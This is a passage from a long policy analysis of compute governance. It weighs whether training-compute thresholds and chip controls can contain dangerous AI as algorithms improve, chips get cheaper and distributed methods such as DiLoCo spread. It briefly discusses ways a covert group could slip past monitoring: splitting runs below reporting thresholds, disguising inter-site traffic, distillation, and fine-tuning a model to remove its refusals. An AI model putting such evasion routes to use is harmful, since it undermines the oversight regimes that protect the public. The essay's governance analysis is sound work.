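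Another objection is that somebody should have found the method by now. Researchers have tried a fair number of alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the good ones roughly match it. That suggests a common limit, though perhaps only for networks trained in the usual way. Byrnes answers that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, do get missed for a long time, and that hard problems can stay open despite large rewards. In 2025 he gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved despite a $1 million prize. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rather rare in technologies with so much profit at stake.

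*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* itself allows for the view that, even if Byrnes's final figure is right, the earliest human-level systems will be barely human-level on the world's biggest clusters, and their later efficiency is irrelevant. This is the most important reply for governance, because regulators would then get some warning and large data centers would matter at the start. Byrnes now expects the warning to be very short, because he thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

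None of these replies rules out Byrnes's scenario. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone will soon discover how it works, and Byrnes gives a wide range for when AGI will arrive, "probably 5–25 years". A government that takes his scenario seriously has good reason to fund safety research for it, but little reason to expect chip controls to help.

### What the frontier models of 2026 used

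Until Anthropic's disclosure of December 4, 2026, outsiders had to guess the size of frontier training runs. Many of the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP took considerably less than that, even including the later stages of training. Earlier estimates had been much higher. For example, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post by Nesov, put one frontier model, probably Claude Mythos 5, at 1.3×10^27 FLOP.

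According to 机器之心, Kaplan concludes from this that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it doesn't limit the speed of its own research. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use a lot of it.

These two claims are consistent because a single run takes up only a small part of the whole budget. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on an H100. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Most of that spending evidently goes to serving customers and to the work that makes the final run so efficient. A rival that had the same 16,000 chips but had not done that work would probably get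 a worse model.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he concedes that it can't see their data. If he's right, one unusually capable company needs 10^26 FLOPs to reach the frontier, and others need more until the methods spread. McCandlish also warns that a legal threshold at 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above that lower threshold by the end of 2028, but the forecast predates Anthropic's disclosure and may have assumed training runs that are too large.

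It is less clear how far the disclosure should move estimates of R0, since the largest models may be exceptions to it. Nesov supposes that one of them, Fable 5.0, released in June, used 3×10^26 FLOP, and reckons that methods available since then cut the compute needed about threefold. If so, someone starting today would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, which would take 16 H100s about 500 years. He guesses 1.5×10^27 FLOP for the larger model that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

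Part of the confusion comes from measuring compute in FLOP, because a count of FLOP doesn't show whether the chips calculated with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Most chips do 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, does them 4.4 times as fast. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained the Opus models with 8-bit numbers, but now suspects it used 16-bit. A rule written in FLOP has to specify 16-bit or 8-bit.

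Other readers worried about covert projects. Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI down, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. One commenter in backslashN's thread concluded that covert projects must be easier than Plan A had modeled, and that a pause could not last as long. The commenter is surely right about the direction, but how much shorter the pause becomes depends on which capability it is supposed to prevent.

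### Biology, cyber attacks and AI research

Specialised biology models need the least compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, used about 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in 2024. That much training would take 160 H100s six months, and a well-funded laboratory can rent that many chips without attracting much notice. A protein model alone doesn't give anyone a weapon, because someone still has to make and test what it designs. For these models, limits on hazardous data and checks on orders for synthetic DNA probably offer more protection than limits on chips.

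So far, models have become better at breaking into computer systems as they have become better at software in general, so training a model with this skill from scratch takes roughly a frontier run, about 10^26 FLOP by Nesov's figures. Few groups can manage that, but an attacker doesn't need to if a good enough model is available to download or steal. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with very little compute, and a patient attacker can use more compute on a single valuable target, where Tillman's finding suggests the extra compute may help. Controls on training therefore delay cyber attackers only until comparable weights are in circulation. After that, only controls on running the model would help.

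Automated AI research is harder to place because it needs compute to train the model, to run many copies of it, and to carry out their experiments. Barnett warns that running many copies could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post from earlier in 2026, gives a reason to doubt this. It estimates that AI was making engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because algorithmic progress also depends on compute for experiments.

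The size of the cluster therefore matters a great deal. By the rule of thumb for running a model, 45 H100s could produce at most about 20,000 tokens a second from a model of the size Nesov guesses for Opus, enough for 400 copies that each write 50 tokens a second. A cluster of 25,000 chips could run more than 200,000 copies. A thief running all 400 copies on 45 chips would have no compute left for the copies' experiments.

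## Algorithmic progress and the falling compute requirement

The figures for R0 apply only to the methods of late 2026. The illustrative model assumes that the requirement falls sixfold a year after that (a = 6), but Barnett cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold. For a capability that takes 10^28 FLOP today, the choice of rate within that range can change when control ends by more than five years. Much of the range comes from differences in what researchers measure.

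### How researchers measure it

The basic method is to choose a capability, such as a score on some test, find the smallest training run that reached it in each year, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against the date. The slope gives the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. If the smallest run took 10^25 FLOP in one year and 10^24 two years later, the factor is the square root of ten, or about 3.2 a year. Some researchers give a halving time instead. If the compute needed halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, so a halving time of eight months means a factor of about 2.8 a year.

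"Algorithmic" is a loose label, because this method counts anything that saves compute, including cleaner data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the gains from data and from models. They trained models on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about seven hours on one H100. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

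The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on whose progress is measured. Frontier progress is how much more a leading developer gets out of the same compute than it did a year earlier, and it brings forward the date when dangerous capabilities first appear. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls for later developers, and it largely determines when someone could reproduce a dangerous capability on an unmonitored cluster. Followers have an easier job because they know the capability is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's answers, which means another developer has already supplied much of the compute.

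The illustrative model simplifies by using one rate for both frontier and catch-up progress. A faster catch-up rate should apply only from the date of first danger, because nobody can copy a system that doesn't exist yet. If a capability needs 10^28 FLOP today, frontier progress is sixfold a year and catch-up progress is sixtyfold, control ends after 3.4 years. That is two years sooner than with the sixfold rate throughout, but later than the 2.6 years that result from applying the sixtyfold rate from today.

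### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predict standard texts. Few models reached exactly the same score, so they fitted a formula relating performance to model size, data and year, and used it to estimate how the compute needed for a given score fell over time. It halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction per year.

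*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given position on its capability scale fell about sixfold each year. Tests stop being informative once models reach nearly full marks, so the paper puts many tests and models on a single statistical scale, where even models that never took the same test can be compared. This estimate covers more recent models and captures abilities from the later stages of training, which a test of text prediction largely misses.

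*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three figures that seem to confirm one another: the eight-month halving time, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues in *Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is unreliable because Gundlach and colleagues measured how cheap models have become to run, not how much compute it takes to train one. They worked from the prices of open models and adjusted for the falling cost of hardware.

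By far the highest figure comes from Aaron Scher, first author of the draft treaty with the 16-chip cap. In a quick analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, he combined estimates of training compute with scores on general capability indexes and drew a line through the models that reached each level with the least compute. He found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on the method.

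Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, probably explain much of the gap between threefold and sixtyfold. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its capability index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Early reasoning training took little compute next to pretraining, so it looks like an enormous gain in efficiency on a chart of scores against compute. But developers can introduce it only once. Distillation also makes newer models look more efficient than they are, because the chart leaves out the teacher model's compute. Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests, and a trend line that starts from an inefficient early model will be too steep. Scher replied to the last objection that the slopes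 stay high, at 16- to 26-fold a year, for several capability levels that don't include those early models.

Anson Ho, first author on both the threefold and the sixfold estimates, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026 and called algorithmic progress the least understood driver of AI progress. Compute governance should measure catch-up, including distillation, because a covert group would use distillation too. Scher's number is therefore hard to dismiss. But it may well describe how fast the compute needed to reach a given test score falls, and the compute needed for long and difficult work probably falls more slowly.

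### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced the historical gains. The estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main inventions of the period in small models, and together these explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from the literature that the inventions they hadn't tested contributed less than another factor of ten.

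They found most of the missing gain by training models of several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, keeps growing as compute grows. Including this effect let them explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer. Progress was much slower for small models, which gained less than 100-fold in eleven years. That is at most about 1.5-fold a year, even lower than the 1.9-fold that follows from Patel and Han's experiments.

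Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If the logarithm of the gain rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the design would make training 5.2 times as efficient for a developer with 10^26 FLOP, but only 2.4 times as efficient for someone with 16 H100s and six months. A regulator who assumed the small cluster gained as much as the frontier developer would overestimate its gain from this one invention by a factor of about two.

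Davidson suspects that AI companies include some of this effect when they measure their own progress. They calculate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match the new model, then divide by the compute used to train the new model. In another invented example, the new model takes 3×10^25 FLOP and the old methods would have needed 10^26, a gain of about threefold. Testing the new methods at last year's scale of 10^25 FLOP shows a 2.5-fold gain. The correction is small because the two runs differ only threefold in size. It could be much larger for a cluster with a thousandth of the frontier's compute.

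If small clusters gained only 1.9-fold a year, it would take about seven years before 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's frontier, compared with 3.2 years at the sixfold rate. Both figures allow for better chips. Seven years is probably an overestimate, because sixteen H100s running for six months perform 10,000 times as many operations as Patel and Han's largest runs and so would get much of the benefit that comes with scale. The discount also doesn't apply to Scher's estimate, because he looked at smaller models that had matched larger ones.

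There is also direct evidence of fast progress on small machines. Volunteers in a public contest compete to train a copy of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model to a fixed level of accuracy. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a more than sixfold speedup per year. Some of the speedup came from code that keeps the chips busier, and contestants tuned everything to a single target, so the rate doesn't directly apply to other training. Most new methods should help small clusters less than they help frontier training, but nobody has measured how much less at the scale relevant to a 16-chip cap.

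### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

The estimates above rest on data from 2025 or earlier, and progress may have sped up since. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reported the perplexity of 13 of the company's models. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other fits give four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). But neither Epoch AI's capability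 index nor METR's shows a break in February 2026.

The loss curve can't establish that algorithmic progress at OpenAI is now seven times as fast, because a larger training run lowers the loss just as a better method does. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved to larger runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's account. He also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI concedes that it tested on only a small amount of text.

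The indexes may have stayed on trend because capability also depends on how a model uses the tokens it writes while working on a problem. A METR research note of December 5, described by Techkoll, suggests that the share of ability that OpenAI's models get from this rather than from pretraining has varied over time. Ability can rise while loss stays flat, as it did with the three Claude Sonnet models. In figures reported by 机器之心, o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

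Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. All this is weak evidence for raising a. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a better reason to raise it, because METR saw internal evidence before concluding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

### Years until a threshold fails

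If a rule applies to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and training a model with a dangerous capability takes exactly 10^26 FLOP today, the time until it takes only C FLOP is ln(10^26/C) / ln a. In the table, 10^24 FLOP is the draft treaty's limit on training, and 10^23 FLOP is within reach of 16 H100s. The table doesn't account for better chips, which shorten the time until a cluster of a given size can train such a model.

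| Annual fall in compute needed | Basis | Years to 10^24 FLOP | Years to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, small models | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | Scher, low end | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | Scher, high end | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The estimates disagree too much for anyone to write a sound threshold for 2030 today. In four years, the capability would take 1.2×10^24 FLOP at the threefold rate, which would still require about 200 H100s to finish in six months. At the sixteenfold rate, it would take 1.5×10^21 FLOP, or about six weeks on a single H100.

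### Lowering the threshold

Regulators could lower the threshold as fast as the requirement falls, but existing law isn't built for this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act allows officials to update the number but gives no formula for doing so, and that one group of researchers recommends raising it to 10^26. Anthropic wants American rules to lower their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. Both proposals respond to a real problem with fixed thresholds, which cover more ordinary models as training runs grow and allow a growing number of capable models to fall below them as methods improve.

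If a government automatically cut its compute threshold sixfold each year, starting at 10^26 FLOP, then after 2.6 years the rule would cover runs that need 160 H100s for six months. About 15 months later it would cover runs that need 16 H100s for the same period. By then it would apply to universities, hospitals and small companies, nearly all doing harmless work, and somebody would have to inspect them. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on the compute figures that developers report, and that none has an independent way to check them. The three also can't rule out that a developer has stayed below a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting a run across reporting boundaries. Distillation is the worst of these for a falling threshold because it takes so little compute.

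One way around the problem is to limit capability directly, since better methods don't weaken such a limit. Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes loss as an early warning but thinks it makes a poor limit, partly because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. In the figures 机器之心 reports, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points lower on the capability index, so a loss limit set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. Any capability limit also requires someone to test the model, and nobody can test a model in a cluster they don't know about.

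### Keeping methods secret

Governments could also try to slow the fall in the compute requirement. The mildest approach is to encourage secrecy, which AI companies already practise for commercial reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki hesitated to publish even OpenAI's loss curve, because it shows competitors more clearly where the company stands.

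Secrecy mainly slows catch-up and has little effect on the frontier developer's own progress. If it reduced catch-up from sixfold to threefold a year, today's frontier capability would be achievable on a 16-chip cluster after 4.8 years instead of 3.2. That delay would be useful, and companies would maintain some secrecy anyway.

It is also fragile. Researchers change jobs, and anyone who can use a model can train on its answers without learning how its developer made it. Others may find the same methods independently. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training on different data and seeing what works. If so, a follower with good AI agents needs fewer leaks than one did in 2023.

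Secrecy also makes it hard to set a compute threshold, because a regulator who doesn't know how efficient the best methods are can't tell which clusters are dangerous. Publishing the methods, as Plan A proposes, would solve this problem but also give them to covert projects. A government could ask companies to disclose their methods to it in confidence, which would ease this tradeoff but create another place from which the methods could leak.

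### Restricting research

Barnett thinks governments would need to put some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He would ideally aim these limits narrowly at work that increases general capabilities and work on distributed training. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly. It helps that few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret program without anyone noticing.

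But researchers can move to a country that refuses to take part, and a government that won't let inspectors into its military data centers may not let them into classified research either. A government without a secret program still has to convince its rivals of that.

It is also hard to decide what a ban should cover. Muon, a training method that first appeared in the GPT-2 contest, was later used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Its inventor tested it on runs that take less than an hour on one machine, so a rule covering such work would have to apply to hobbyists. In Patel and Han's small models, better data also saved three times as much compute as better model recipes did, so a ban that covered only model design would miss most of the gain. Scale-dependent methods, which help only in very large runs, are easier to restrict. Researchers need large runs to confirm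 that these methods work, so a limit on such runs would slow their development.

Interviews with human researchers would also reveal much less once AI does the research. By April 2026, AI agents had set four of the contest's records. A government that wants to rely on this kind of restriction should have it in force before AI can replace most researchers, which Lifland and colleagues expect to happen during 2027.

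## Cheaper chips, distributed training and controls over long timelines

Even if governments stopped algorithmic progress completely, chips would keep getting cheaper, and a group with a fixed budget could train a larger model every year. This matters little compared with better algorithms over two or three years, but over two or three decades it could be enough on its own to make controls ineffective.

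### What a dollar of chips buys

Hardware price-performance is the computing speed a dollar of chips buys, measured in FLOP per second per dollar. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that it grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's older *Trends in GPU price performance* estimated slower growth, with a doubling every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

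Most of the recent gain came from new generations of chips. The H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raised its performance per dollar by only about 25% after inflation. The GB300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, provides 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Overall price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The 49% figure therefore depends a good deal on which launches fall within a three-year window.

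Lower-precision arithmetic adds further gains that Epoch AI's measure doesn't count. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in them, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones scores the same for both. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) puts the extra gain from specialized features such as smaller number formats at up to a factor of ten. Developers can't repeat that gain many times, because chips have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4.

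The illustrative model assumes that an unmonitored cluster improves by a factor of g = 1.4 each year. That fits a cap on the number of chips, since Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds that 16-bit speed rose 36% a year. If money is the limit instead, g is 1.49, and control over a capability that takes 10^28 FLOP today ends about two months sooner. But the draft treaty states its cap in H100 equivalents, so the permitted number of chips shrinks as chips improve. If inspectors enforced that strictly, g would be 1 and control would last about a year longer.

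### The price of a frontier run in 2035 and 2045

To do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a cluster has to sustain 1.2×10^19 FLOP per second. Training runs reach only part of a chip's rated speed, so at an assumed utilization of 40%, the cluster needs a rated speed of 2.9×10^19 FLOP per second. At the end of 2025, the latest quarter Epoch AI has measured, a dollar bought about 1.4×10^12 bit-operations per second, which is 8.75×10^10 FLOP per second at 16 bits. At that price, the chips would cost about $330 million. A cluster built only from H100s would need 29,000 of them, costing $760 million. Both figures leave out servers, networking, buildings and power.

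| Cost of the chips, in 2025 dollars | At the measured rate (doubling every 1.7 years) | At half that rate (doubling every 3.4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $330 million | $330 million |
| After 10 years | $6 million | $45 million |
| After 20 years | $114,000 | $6 million |

Algorithmic progress has a much larger effect than cheaper chips, which cut the cost 54-fold in a decade. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it falls 59,000-fold in a decade, and even at the 1.9-fold rate from Patel and Han's small models, it falls about 600-fold. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7×10^21 FLOP after ten years, which one H100 could do in seven weeks. Nobody knows whether algorithms can improve at that pace for so long, but progress would have to slow drastically before chip prices became the main concern.

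A treaty that restricts research is meant to slow algorithmic progress. If algorithms stopped improving, a budget that now buys 10^23 FLOP in six months would buy 10^26 after 17 years at the measured rate of hardware progress, or after 35 years at half that rate. If a capability takes 10^28 FLOP, the same budget would reach it after 29 or 58 years, respectively. A ten-year pause could therefore leave the chip market alone if its caps had a wide safety margin, but a pause meant to last until 2060 would probably have to regulate it.

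### How much cheaper chips can get

Estimates of the physical limit mostly concern energy. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, estimates that the energy efficiency of CMOS chips, the standard silicon kind, could still improve 50- to 1,000-fold. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum at around 100 femtojoules per operation and describes the long historical trend as already flattening. An H100 uses about 700 femtojoules for each 16-bit operation at full speed, so that minimum would leave only a sevenfold gain. Going further would take new devices and materials. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that these could bring the total gain to about a millionfold as chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

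An energy limit makes a low purchase price less useful, although it doesn't directly limit how low the price can go. Running 29,000 H100s for 100 days takes about 49 million kilowatt-hours, which costs $5 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the price of chips fell by a factor of 54 but their energy efficiency stayed the same, the electricity would cost almost as much as the chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses energy costs alone to derive a hardware ceiling of 100,000 times today's computation per dollar. If computation per dollar grew by 49% a year, it would reach that ceiling in 29 years. But the ceiling assumes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper, and other bottlenecks may come first.

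Slow progress in memory could limit how quickly chips get cheaper. According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, the newest manufacturing processes at TSMC and Intel fit less than 20% more on-chip memory, after a long period with little improvement, even though the parts that do the arithmetic are still shrinking. Competition could still lower prices. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025, largely because Google pays its manufacturing partners' margins and not Nvidia's.

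A 54-fold fall in price is near the bottom of the range of energy-efficiency gains that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible, and the 2,900-fold fall behind the $114,000 figure is well above the top. The table's slower column therefore seems the better guess for the second decade. Even at that rate, today's frontier run would cost $6 million, which thousands of organizations could afford.

### Training across many sites

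A group that can't build one large cluster might combine many small ones. Ordinary training makes this hard because the chips exchange their results after every step. With a typical home upload speed, training a model with 671 billion weights that way would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, greatly reduces the traffic. With M sites, one round works as follows:

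1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a number of steps, from about 30 to 500, and ends with slightly different weights, θ_m.
3. It calculates how far it has moved, Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. In later versions it compresses this difference, for example by sending only the largest entries with a few bits each. It keeps the remainder and adds it to the next round's difference.
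5. The sites average the differences, Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M)/M, and move the shared weights to θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the move. The next round starts from there. (DiLoCo itself also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds.)

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind up to March 2026. The run trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers that anyone could contribute over the ordinary internet. Each participant trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only 64 values from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold compression. Combined with exchanging only every 30 steps, it cut traffic more than 4,000-fold.

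The run took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, estimated at six operations per weight per token. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 times as much compute, and Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 is about 600 times as much. The finished model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. But the run used nearly five times the compute that 16 H100s can provide in six months, and it stayed below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The smallest participants had eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, about as fast as 18 H100s, so most of the network could have run on unmonitored clusters just above the cap.

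The gap between decentralized and frontier training runs has been closing. Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years at those rates. It doubts that they will, because volunteers have never pooled enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have done about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin is a more worrying comparison, because its equipment is worth some $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI expects no catch-up this decade, which is reassuring if advanced AI arrives in 2028 but is little evidence about 2045.

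Efficiency also falls as sites are added. In one set of experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If every eightfold increase had the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a centralized one. A covert run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 1,800 clusters of 16 H100s without this loss and about 11,000 with it. Hiding that many clusters and the traffic between them would require a very large conspiracy.

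Large companies can distribute training more easily because they own big sites and fast lines. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require sites to wait for each other. A central program merges whatever updates arrive within a short window, gives more influence to sites that have processed more data, and lets a failed site rejoin later. Models trained this way matched conventionally trained ones at up to 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, eight separate groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for the conventional method. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a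 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centers can provide. Nobody has published a frontier-scale run of this kind.

Whether regulators can control training spread across many sites depends partly on who coordinates it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for one organization that trains at several sites, and "decentralised" for many contributors without a central coordinator. If Google splits a run between four regions, a regulator can still ask it for a report. A network without an owner has nobody to license and no obvious way to shut it down. An intermediate case is a customer who rents from several cloud companies and keeps each share below the reporting threshold. The cloud companies might notice the traffic between the shares if they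 pooled their records, but that traffic can be infrequent. In one decentralized run, the sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, and they could have waited longer.

Kryś and colleagues also point out that low-communication training lets a developer spread its chips across sites but doesn't reduce how many it needs. Whoever has the most chips can adopt the same methods and so keeps the advantage. Distributed training therefore weakens export controls, which limit a country's total chips, less than it weakens caps on cluster size.

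### Capping memory

Barnett mentions a limit on memory as one possible answer. In DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself and the data used to update it. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to train a model with 80 billion weights. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus models have 3.6 trillion weights in total. If so, a site would need more than 700 H100s to hold one during training. A memory cap would therefore keep small sites from training the largest models with DiLoCo, however many of them joined.

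Sites can get around the cap by dividing the model itself. Pluralis Research, a startup, has trained a model with 8 billion weights in which each participant held only some of the layers. This takes more communication, but communication shrinks relative to computation as models grow, because the data to be sent increases in proportion to a layer's width and the computation in proportion to the width squared. The method therefore suits the large models that the cap is supposed to prevent. Participants in the Covenant run also moved some of their training records out of the chips' memory when those records weren't in use, so a cap that counts only memory on AI chips would miss part of the capacity.

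Lowering the cap has the same drawback as lowering a compute threshold, since it would soon affect ordinary research servers. Barnett suggests that intelligence agencies could search for such networks directly and that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a competent group might disguise it.

### Will a few companies still make the chips?

Controls on new chips depend on the supply chain staying as concentrated as it is now. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In 2025 three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, made nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory next to the processor. Kryś and colleagues note that this memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

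China has the strongest reasons to change this. Huawei and Cambricon already sell AI chips, although China can't buy EUV machines and its factories have to use older equipment. Export controls slow Chinese chipmakers down but also guarantee them customers at home. These companies may well need most of a decade to catch up in both lithography and memory. Still, it would be surprising if a country with so much money and so many engineers depended on foreign suppliers in 2045. If chip progress slowed near physical limits, China could catch up more easily because the leading chipmakers would stop pulling ahead.

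Long timelines most weaken the controls that one side imposes on another. A complete Chinese supply chain would largely end the leverage of American export controls on China, and it would let China supply third countries. Chips could still be counted, because the two supply chains would have only a few dozen advanced factories between them, and these would be easy to find. A treaty that included China could put inspectors in all of them, which is how the draft treaty would track production.

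A new manufacturing method that didn't need giant factories would be worse for both kinds of control. Barnett thinks this is unlikely in the near term because chipmaking is among the most complicated industrial processes ever developed, and new processes have historically taken decades to mature. EUV lithography, for example, took about thirty years to go from the first experiments to mass production in 2019. This history is good evidence about 2035 but weaker evidence about 2050, because a method now in a laboratory would have time to mature by then, perhaps with AI doing much of the engineering. The end of CMOS improvements would also push companies toward new devices, and it is unknown whether making them will require ASML's machines.

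### What governments can do with twenty years

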